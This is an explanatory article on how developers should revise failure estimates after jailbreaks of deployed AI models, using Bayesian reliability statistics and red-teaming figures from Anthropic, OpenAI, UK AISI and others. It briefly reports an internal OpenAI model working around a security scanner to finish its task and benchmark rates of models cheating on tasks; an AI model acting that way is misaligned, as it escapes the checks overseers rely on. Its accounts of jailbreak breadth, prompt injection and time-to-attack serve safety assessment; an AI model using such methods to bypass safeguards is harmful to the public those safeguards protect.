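# How observed failures of deployed AI models should change predictions of further failures

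## Safeguards, failures and what there is to predict

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's protections. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone late that evening, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), and restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. The company called the flaw narrow, but the government treated it as grave. Two weeks after the shutdown, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, still described the flaw's severity as contested.

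Disputes of this sort depend on a prediction. When someone finds a failure in an AI model that the public already uses, the developer and the authorities have to judge how many more there are, how often people will run into them, and whether other models have them too. The methods for this come partly from statistics and reliability engineering, where people have long estimated the number of hidden defects from the few that showed up, and partly from red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail in order to find its flaws.

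### How developers protect a deployed model

A deployed model is one that people outside its developer can use. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful answers. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, and developers combine several kinds.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model further, changing its weights, until it declines dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that run during a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Some classifiers read the text, and CNAS notes that others read the model's internal activity. Access limits restrict who may use a model. Monitoring happens afterwards, when the developer searches records of past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days for Fable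 5, partly for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes much the same layers, which it calls model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Developers use several layers of safeguards because no single layer is perfect. A classifier, wherever its threshold is set, will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate choice to err towards caution by having the classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch and accepted that the model would turn down reasonable requests.

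### What counts as a failure

A failure occurs when the system as a whole does something its safeguards were there to prevent. People dispute both parts of that definition. In June 2026 an AI researcher posted a demonstration in which Fable 5 kept answering despite its own refusals. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because the independent classifiers guarding against the worst uses were still in place. That reply suits the company, but it follows from the layered design, because someone who gets past the refusals has beaten one safeguard out of several.

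What counts as a failure also depends on a policy that sets out what the safeguards are meant to prevent. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block many low-risk ones as a safety margin, so a user who gets a low-risk request through has bypassed a block without reaching anything the company considers very dangerous. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it runs under, does not count as a failure, because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself. A government may well draw these lines differently, so two people can count different numbers of failures for the same model even if they agree about what happened.

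Test results have the same problem. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a stated set that get past the safeguards. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 requests that an earlier study had treated as harmful. That study reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and answering the other two would not break it.

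The scoring can also mislead, because another AI system often decides whether an attack worked. In one worked example, two models each fail on exactly half of the attacks, and the automated judge is right 80% of the time about both. The expected measured failure rate is still 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge more often counts unsuccessful attacks as successes for the first model and more often misses successful attacks for the second.

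Failures also differ in who causes them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and prompts the model in a way that gets past its safeguards. In an indirect prompt injection, the user may be innocent. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines this as an attack in which someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as a document, a web page or a support ticket. Some misbehaviour involves no attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model, then used only inside the company, that worked around a security scanner to carry out its task. The company paused the model's use and rebuilt the safeguards.

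These kinds of failure need separate estimates, because the gap between two models on one kind can be a poor guide to the gap on another. The testing company Gray Swan runs a separate benchmark for each kind in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the results up to early December 2026, a single jailbreak attempt for help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, roughly double. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Neon in 8.0%, ten times as often.

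### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A jailbreak is universal if it works on many different harmful requests and narrow if it works on only one or a few. The standard example of a universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", a text from the early days of ChatGPT. Users could attach it to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content, and get an answer.

There is less agreement on how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, so a technique that unblocked all of hacking but nothing in biology would qualify. On the severity scale that CNAS recommends, the same technique would get the middle grade, below one that works across several domains. Anthropic also defines a minor jailbreak, which unblocks only requests that are ambiguous or fall within the safety margin.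 The company expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. It thinks people will probably find universal ones eventually, though at the end of June 2026 it knew of none for Fable 5.

Breadth is better treated as a matter of degree, as newer rating schemes do. In the scale that Anthropic drafted in July, a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and the score rises with the number of distinct tasks the technique unlocks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had since proposed a rating system that also includes scope. Grading breadth makes sense partly because a serious attack usually takes several steps, and an attacker whose jailbreak covers only one has to find other help for the rest.

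### One set of weights, many copies

Engineers who predict breakdowns in trucks or pumps can usually assume that the machines fail independently. If 1,000 pumps each have a 1% chance of failing this year, about ten will fail, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is practically zero.

If 1,000 servers each run a copy of the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that the model's weights contain a certain flaw, the expected number of flawed copies is again ten. But the actual number is either zero, with probability 99%, or 1,000. Once someone demonstrates the flaw in one copy, we know that the other 999 have it too. The flaw is like a design defect in a factory product, which every unit shares.

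As a result, one person's discovery can immediately be used against the whole deployment. For example, the AI safety group FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a publicly available jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, for anyone with API access.

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one try and work on the next, even against the same copy of a model. Its probability of success is the same for every copy. Some safeguards also sit outside the model's weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the site DeepLearning.AI, calls them identical apart from the subjects on which Fable 5 declines to answer or gives degraded answers. A weakness in the shared weights would be present in both, but a flaw in Fable 5's safety classifiers would not affect Mythos 5, which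 runs without them and which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners.

### Three quantities to predict

"More failures are likely" can refer to the number of distinct flaws in a model, the chance that the next user or query triggers one, or the effort needed to find the next one. People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence for each is different.

Nobody can observe the number of distinct flaws directly. A list of reported jailbreaks gives a minimum, but that minimum depends on whether ten similar prompts count as ten flaws or as one failure family. A failure family is a group of failures thought to share a cause, so that one fix might stop them all.

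The chance of meeting a flaw is easier to measure, as long as one specifies who is using the model and how many tries they make. In one set of totals from Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, 157,308 of 5.7 million messages (2.8%) broke a model's safeguards, and 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. The participants were all trying to break the safeguards, so neither figure describes ordinary customers.

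Repeated tries account for much of such gaps. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that with p at 1%, this chance reaches 98% after 392 tries, a number they took from a published experiment. They also tested the effect on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. An earlier study had given the model plain requests once each, without a jailbreak, and scored 31% of them as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues gave it the same requests fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and got at least one success on 83%. Their judge was not identical to the earlier study's, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

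Better safeguards increase the effort needed to break a model, which testers measure in hours, attempts or money. CNAS recounts that in January 2026, Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, though testers did find narrow ones. In February, the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two figures concern different companies' safeguards, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to better tools, but effort estimates do go out of date when attackers improve. Results also differ widely between models tested at the same time. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke two of four models for under $300 each and failed to break the other two.

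One finding can change these quantities by very different amounts. Suppose a model answers ten million requests a day, and its developer knows of three flaws that together let through 200 harmful answers a day, or 20 per million requests. A red-teamer then finds a fourth flaw that only very oddly formed requests can trigger, and the logs show about two such requests a day. The number of known flaws has risen by a third, and the developer should probably raise its estimate of the total too, but the chance that the next request meets a known flaw has risen only from 20 to 20.2 per million.

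If someone then publishes the odd wording and thousands of people copy it, the rate rises steeply even though the number of flaws in the model doesn't change. If the red-teamer found four flaws in one afternoon, a fifth would probably take little effort to find, but it would probably be hard to find if the first four took six months of full-time searching.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic for revising any such estimate is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The prior is the probability that somebody gives to a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is. Then:

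posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a claim A and evidence E, P(A given E) equals P(E given A) × P(A) / P(E), and the same holds for the rival claim B. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the prior odds, P(A) / P(B), multiplied by P(E given A) / P(E given B).

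Suppose a developer is unsure whether a new model's safeguards are weak or strong. A skilled team would find a universal jailbreak within a day with probability 90% if they are weak and 10% if they are strong. Earlier testing went well, so the developer puts the chance of weak safeguards at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The team then finds a universal jailbreak within a day. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 9. This single finding raises the developer's probability of weak safeguards from 10% to 50%.

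Suppose the team had found only a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to these, so assume the probability of finding one is 99% if the safeguards are weak and 90% if they are strong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, which raises the developer's probability that the safeguards are weak from 10% to about 11%.

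## How much a single failure should move an estimate

When outsiders got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, some people thought the failure discredited the safeguards, and others thought it was hardly surprising. These reactions roughly match the likelihood ratios in the two examples above, 9 and 1.1 respectively.

### "Refuted" and "no news"

*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Sy and Hudgins reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way through Fable 5's safeguards. The officials acted within hours.

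Developers test safeguards to predict what will happen after release. Anthropic said its own staff, government bodies and private firms had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 before launch, and that the model's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. When a model with that record fails in its first week, it is reasonable to suspect the tests missed something and more failures will follow.

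Someone who already expected a failure has little reason to change their estimate when it happens. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably out of reach for every developer. After the shutdown, it argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the industry would have to stop releasing new models. Matthias Urlichs, a reader of Schneier on Security, commented that the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had jailbroken just about every model, so the jailbreak of Fable 5 was no surprise.

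The "no news" argument is about whether flaws exist, while the "refuted" argument is about how common they are or how easy they are to find. If someone is 99.9% sure that a new model has at least one flaw, a jailbreak only raises that to 100%. But they could be sure that a flaw exists without knowing whether one attempt in ten succeeds or one in ten million. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so a tenfold rise in p cuts the effort to a tenth. Someone can therefore be entirely unsurprised by a jailbreak and still have to raise their estimate of p several times over.

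### The beta-binomial update

A beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about p. It gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β).

Suppose that in n independent attempts the safeguards fail f times and hold the other n − f times. For a given p, the probability of that record is proportional to p^f × (1 − p)^(n−f). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weights by this probability, which simply adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(α + f, β + n − f). The predicted chance that the next attempt succeeds is the posterior's mean:

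(α + f) / (α + β + n)

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. The parameters α and β act as counts of failures and blocked attempts from imagined earlier testing.

After n blocked attempts and no failures, the predicted failure rate is α/(α + β + n). If the next attempt gets through, the predicted rate becomes (α + 1)/(α + β + n + 1). After a long run of blocked attempts the two denominators are almost equal, so the first failure multiplies the predicted rate by about (α + 1)/α.

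With α and β both equal to 1, the prior is uniform, so every value of p is equally probable. After 999 blocked attempts, the predicted rate is 1/1001. If the thousandth attempt succeeds, the predicted rate roughly doubles to 2/1002, or 1 in 501.

Car makers use the same arithmetic. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In one of its examples, three sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters, which gives predicted miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The first miss doubles the estimate, the second raises it by half, and each further miss raises it by a smaller proportion.

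### What α expresses

The estimate doubles when α is 1, but it rises elevenfold when α is 0.1 and by only a tenth when α is 10. The reason is easier to see without the beta distribution. Under any prior, the chance of a failure on the next attempt is the average of p, and the chance of failures on the next two attempts is the average of p². The chance of a second failure given a first is therefore the average of p² divided by the average of p. Compared with the original estimate, it has grown by a factor of

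1 + (standard deviation of p / mean of p)²

For a beta distribution with a low mean, the squared term is about 1/α, which gives (α + 1)/α again. A smaller α therefore means one was less sure what kind of system this was. The table compares three people who all predict a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 just before the first failure.

| α | Probability, before the failure, that the true rate is below 1 in a million | Predicted rate after the failure |
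|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically zero | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 10.9 in 1,000 |

The person with α = 10 has perhaps seen many such systems, all failing about once in 1,000 attempts, and learns little from one more failure. The person with α = 0.1 thinks the system is either extremely good or rather bad and can't tell which, so a single failure largely convinces them that it is rather bad.

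Blocked attempts lower the estimate but don't change α. In this model, a developer should double its estimate after a first failure whether it has run 1,000 clean tests or 100,000, although the estimate it doubles is much smaller after 100,000.

The right value of α depends on the kind of failure. Narrow jailbreaks are found in every model, so α should be fairly high for them and the "no news" reaction is about right. A single universal jailbreak should move an estimate a lot, because one developer's safeguards withstood 1,700 hours of red-teaming while another's lasted less than six. The Amazon finding was much closer to a narrow jailbreak. The researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could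 write the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's own account, but the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins that many security experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted.

### If someone thought the safeguards were perfect

One failure refutes the claim that safeguards never fail. Discussion of such claims goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, explains that under Laplace's uniform prior, the probability that the sun will always rise stays at exactly zero, however many sunrises we have seen. A uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuous range of failure rates and leaves none for a rate of exactly zero.

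In 1939 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving a failure rate of exactly zero half of the prior probability and spreading the other half evenly over all possible rates. After n successes and no failures, the probability of "never fails" is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). For safeguards that have blocked 999 attempts, this is 1000/1001. The predicted failure rate is the probability that the safeguards are imperfect, 1/1001, times their expected failure rate if they are, also 1/1001, or about one in a million. If the next attempt gets through, the probability of "never fails" drops to zero and the predicted rate rises about 2,000-fold to 1 in 501, the same as under the uniform prior.

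So a customer who gave a probability of one half to Fable 5's safeguards being perfect had good reason to be shocked when they failed. But Anthropic had never claimed they were perfect, and as Costa points out, Jeffreys's figure of one half can't come from the data. Costa also discusses a recent proposal that one should have full "confidence" in a law until the first exception and none afterwards. Costa accepts that this can work as a rule for action, for instance in industrial quality control, but objects that it doesn't measure how probable the law is.

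### The rule of three

Often no failure has been observed yet. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If 300 parachutes all open, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 will fail.

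The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. However, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is when people read the bound as a best estimate. With a uniform prior, the best estimate after n cases without the event is only about 1/n.

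In January 2026, 198,000 red-teaming attempts found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 1 in 66,000 attempts. That bound is too low if many of the attempts were variations on the same few ideas, because there were then far fewer than 198,000 independent trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking, for any report of zero events, how thoroughly the investigators looked as well as how many cases they studied.

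The first failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If λ = n × p is the expected number of failures, the chance of at most one failure is approximately e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 4.74. For 1,000 trials, the bound rises from about 3 to about 4.7 failures per 1,000, an increase of 58%. The best estimate doubles, but the bound rises proportionally less because it already allowed for a failure rate above the best estimate.

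The failure also sets a lower bound on the failure rate. A record with no failures is compatible with a rate of zero, but after one failure in 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at least about 1 in 20,000.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies two weaknesses of the rule. It stops being simple once there is a failure, and combining several bounds compounds its pessimism. Suppose an attacker must beat two safeguards that fail independently, and each has held in 1,000 trials. Multiplying the two bounds gives 9 in a million. With uniform priors, there is about a 0.8% chance that the attacker's true chance of success is higher, so the product is roughly a 99% bound rather than a 95% one.

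### Conservative Bayesian inference

A beta prior specifies how likely every possible failure rate is, and hardly anyone could defend one in such detail. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as nuclear power plant protection systems, have a method for this problem called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed it in a series of papers from 2011 on, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for an important class of cases. The assessor states only the probabilities that the evidence supports. The method then applies Bayes' rule to every prior compatible with those probabilities and takes the least favourable answer.

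Strigini and Povyakalo looked at an assessor who can defend just one number, the probability that the software never fails. Suppose that this is 90% and that the software then works correctly 1,000 times in a row. The chance that it will work the next 1,000 times depends on how often it would fail if it is imperfect, which the assessor has left open. If it would fail often, the first 1,000 runs would almost certainly have exposed it. If it would fail extremely rarely, it would probably get through the next 1,000 runs too. The worst case is in between, at a failure rate of about 1 in 1,400, and even then the chance of 1,000 more successes is 97.4%, compared with the 90% the assessor could guarantee before the test.

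If the software then fails once, the guaranteed figure drops to zero. The failure rules out perfection, which leaves only the 10% about which the assessor had no evidence. In the worst case, such software fails practically every time. Many people would find this absurd after 1,000 successes. Salako and Muhammad reply that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs allow. The zero means the stated evidence can't support any assurance; it is not a prediction that the software will fail.

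To keep some assurance after a failure, the assessor must also give some probability to a band of low but not negligible failure rates, say from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The band needs a lower limit because otherwise, in the worst case, all of the band's probability sits at rates so close to zero that a failure practically rules them out. It needs an upper limit because later successes can't prove that the failure rate is below that limit. With an upper limit of 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed chance of 10,000 further successes can never exceed 0.99999^10,000, or 90.5%, however long the software runs without another failure. With an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, it can never exceed 0.005%. Without the failure, the guarantee would approach 100% in both cases, if the assessor had given some probability to perfection.

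Salako and Muhammad also calculate how many runs it takes to justify a 99% chance that the next 46 will all succeed. The conservative assessors in this comparison keep only three probabilities from the uniform prior: that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, that it is inside a band starting there, and that it is above the band. Salako and Muhammad include the failed runs in the totals and cautiously assume that repairs do not make the software more reliable.

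| Prior | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4,602 | 9,229 | 13,855 |
| Conservative, band up to 1 in 10,000 | 46,861 | 52,320 | 75,760 |
| Conservative, band up to 1 in 100,000 | 40,440 | 62,567 | 86,230 |

The conservative assessors need five to ten times as much testing as an assessor with a uniform prior. But the first failure doubles the requirement under the uniform prior and raises it by only 12% or 55% under the conservative priors, because those were already pessimistic. If the band reached beyond about 1 in 4,600, no amount of testing would be enough after one failure.

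All of these figures assume that the runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when a conservative assessor doubts this and the other evidence is weak, their confidence in the software eventually falls as failure-free runs accumulate. This is because bad software can also produce a long perfect record if the tests resemble each other. In the worst case that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes, if the software misses its target, the tests depend on each other in a way that makes a clean record likely. Red-teamers who keep trying variants of one attack would produce the same effect.

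### How much depends on the prior

The main objection to this is that the answer depends on the prior, and people can choose different ones. Even for people who know nothing about the failure rate, statisticians have proposed several priors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that these can lead to conflicting estimates when no event has yet occurred. After 999 blocked attempts, the uniform prior gives a predicted failure rate of 1 in 1,001. The Jeffreys prior, with α and β both at one half, gives 1 in 2,000. A prior with α and β close to zero gives practically zero. If the next attempt gets through, the estimate doubles under the uniform prior, triples under the Jeffreys prior and rises by an enormous factor under the third.

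The estimates after the failure are much closer together, though, at 1 in 501, 1 in 667 and 1 in 1,000. In such cases, people who disagree about how far to move an estimate mostly disagree about where it should have been before. This does not hold if someone starts with a strong prior based on a lot of earlier experience, which one failure will not outweigh.

A strong prior should come from data, and often it can. If the failure rates of comparable earlier models averaged 2% with a standard deviation of 2%, a first failure should double the estimate for a new model under the formula above. With a standard deviation of 6%, the estimate should rise tenfold. Using earlier rates this way works only if the new model resembles the old ones and it makes sense to pool the types of attack behind those rates.

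Conservative inference reduces the dependence on the prior but doesn't remove it. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that when the required reliability is extremely high, the few probabilities the assessor states strongly influence the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against this general kind of caution, saying it is better to be "candid than conservative" because pessimistic figures can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a developer knows from long use that its old safeguards fail twice in 1,000 attempts, and the new ones have held in 1,000 tests. The rule of three gives the new safeguards an upper bound of 3 failures in 1,000, so a developer who compared that bound with the old rate would keep the old safeguards. The uniform prior's estimate for the new ones is about 1 in 1,000, which favours switching.

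A best estimate is the better guide for comparing two options, while a worst-case figure is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a safeguard at all when a single failure would be very harmful. In either case, the calculation is easy to repeat with the prior's parameter α set to 0.1, 1 and 10. If the decision is the same each time, the developer doesn't need to settle which prior is right. If the decision changes, the developer should find out how much similar systems have differed in the past before acting on the failure.

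## What search effort and secrecy do to the record

The formulas so far use the number of failures and the number of attempts. News of a jailbreak usually includes only the failures. A report that someone found a universal jailbreak could describe an hour of lucky guesses or months of work by specialists, and these should lead to opposite conclusions about the model.

### The same find after 1, 40 and 120 hours

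Suppose a model is either hardened or soft. Skilled testers find one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours of search in a hardened model and one per 10 hours in a soft one. Earlier evidence gives odds of 9 to 1 that the model is hardened. Then a tester finds a universal jailbreak.

If finds come at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of searching for t hours without success is e^(−λt), and the probability of a first find at about hour t is proportional to λ × e^(−λt). With λ at 0.1 for the soft model and 0.0001 for the hardened one, the likelihood ratio in favour of "soft" is

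1,000 × e^(−0.0999t)

The factor of 1,000 comes from the find itself, because any given hour of searching is 1,000 times more likely to find a failure in a soft model. The other factor comes from the earlier hours of searching that found nothing, and it halves with roughly every seven of those hours.

| Hours of search before the find | Likelihood ratio for "soft" | Probability that the model is soft |
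|---|---|---|
| 1 | 905 | 99% |
| 40 | 18 | 67% |
| 120 | 0.006 | 0.07% |

Before the search, the probability that the model was soft was 10%. If the tester takes more than 69 hours to find a failure, that probability falls, because the tester would almost certainly have broken a soft model sooner.

The wording of a report also matters. "Testers needed 120 hours" practically rules out a soft model, while "Testers found a jailbreak within 120 hours" makes a soft model about 90% likely. This is because a soft model almost always fails within that time, and a hardened one has only a 1.2% chance of doing so.

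Real models can fall between soft and hardened. Suppose we move 5 percentage points of prior probability from the hardened type to a middling type that yields one universal jailbreak per 200 hours. Finding a jailbreak after 120 hours then makes the middling type 62% likely. A late find is therefore strong evidence that a model isn't soft, but much weaker evidence that it is hardened.

### Anthropic's 1,736 hours

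Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on search effort. It covers four successive classifier systems that guarded Claude models. Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 to get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column counts attacks that worked on all eight.

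| Classifier system | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages, a cheap one and an expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final system is the one that withstood about 1,700 hours of testing in the January 2026 result. Its single high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, so by the rule of three, the rate at which these testers would find one is below about one per 580 hours, with 95% confidence. That rules out the soft model in the example, but it doesn't show that the system is hardened. A system with one universal jailbreak per 2,000 hours would have a 42% chance of passing the same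 test.

The evidence that the final system is better than the older ones is also weaker than it appears from the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none 32% of the time. The chance of finding at most one high-risk flaw in that many queries would be 12% at the first system's rate and about half at the two-stage system's rate.

Anthropic also changed the terms between the second and third systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers the grading criteria, and stopped counting their queries against a credit allowance. Testers who no longer have to ration queries may send more of them per idea, which would lower the number of flaws found per query even if the safeguards were no better. Better instructions and higher pay for universal jailbreaks should have raised that number.

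Hours are also hard to count. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total from activity logs, but relied on testers' reports for the time each find took. The final test works out to 114 attempts per hour, or about one every half-minute. People can't think up new attacks that fast, so many attempts were probably repeats, small variations or scripted.

### Finds within hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a very different record. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in May 2026 UK AISI staff could still identify major safety gaps in every leading model they had examined.

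We learn little about a model when testers who always succeed break it. UK AISI would probably break both a well-defended model and a weakly defended one, so the likelihood ratio for another success is close to 1. The time it took is more informative. For two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours.

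In April 2026 UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 within six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. For Fable 5, CNAS reports that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it knew of no universal jailbreaks. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account that cites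 OpenAI's safety report.

These times don't all measure the same thing. The 7-hour find required a new attack, whereas the 10-minute find used a public one and so excludes the time someone else spent inventing it. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, called time to attack "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). On one model, his team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. A reported time should therefore come with the kind of harm, the type of access and a description of the searchers.

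Automation makes hours even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard graphics processor for one part of its automated red-teaming. That figure counts only the model under attack, not the models attacking it. The attackers could also read the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI says it mitigated, while four private red-teaming organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria. FAR.AI avoids the problem of interpreting hours by estimating an attacker's cost in dollars.

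### A clean record covers only the methods used

UK AISI announced a new search method on February 17, 2026, between Anthropic's result and the GPT-5.5 test. Those two tests involved different companies' safeguards, but Anthropic's two-stage system allows a comparison on one set of safeguards. Testers in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

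The first generation of these classifiers has a similar history. In 2024, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on that generation. When Anthropic later retested its own implementation of the same design, testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each.

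The total rate at which attackers find jailbreaks is the sum of the rates for each method they might use, and a test measures only the methods its testers tried. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that, within six months, someone will invent a method that breaks its model in about 10 hours. An attacker with 100 hours at the end of that period then has at least a 20% chance of success. More testing with today's methods would not lower that 20%, even if the developer ran 10 million hours without finding a jailbreak.

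That figure has to come from the history of attack methods, which is short and not encouraging. Davies said that over two years, his team responded to every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks. If a developer also searched seriously for new methods and found none, that would be some evidence that outsiders won't find one soon either.

### Counting the searches that failed

An average time to a jailbreak usually covers only successful searches. The 27 hours above is such an average, since testers who found nothing have no discovery time to include. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, corrects for this.

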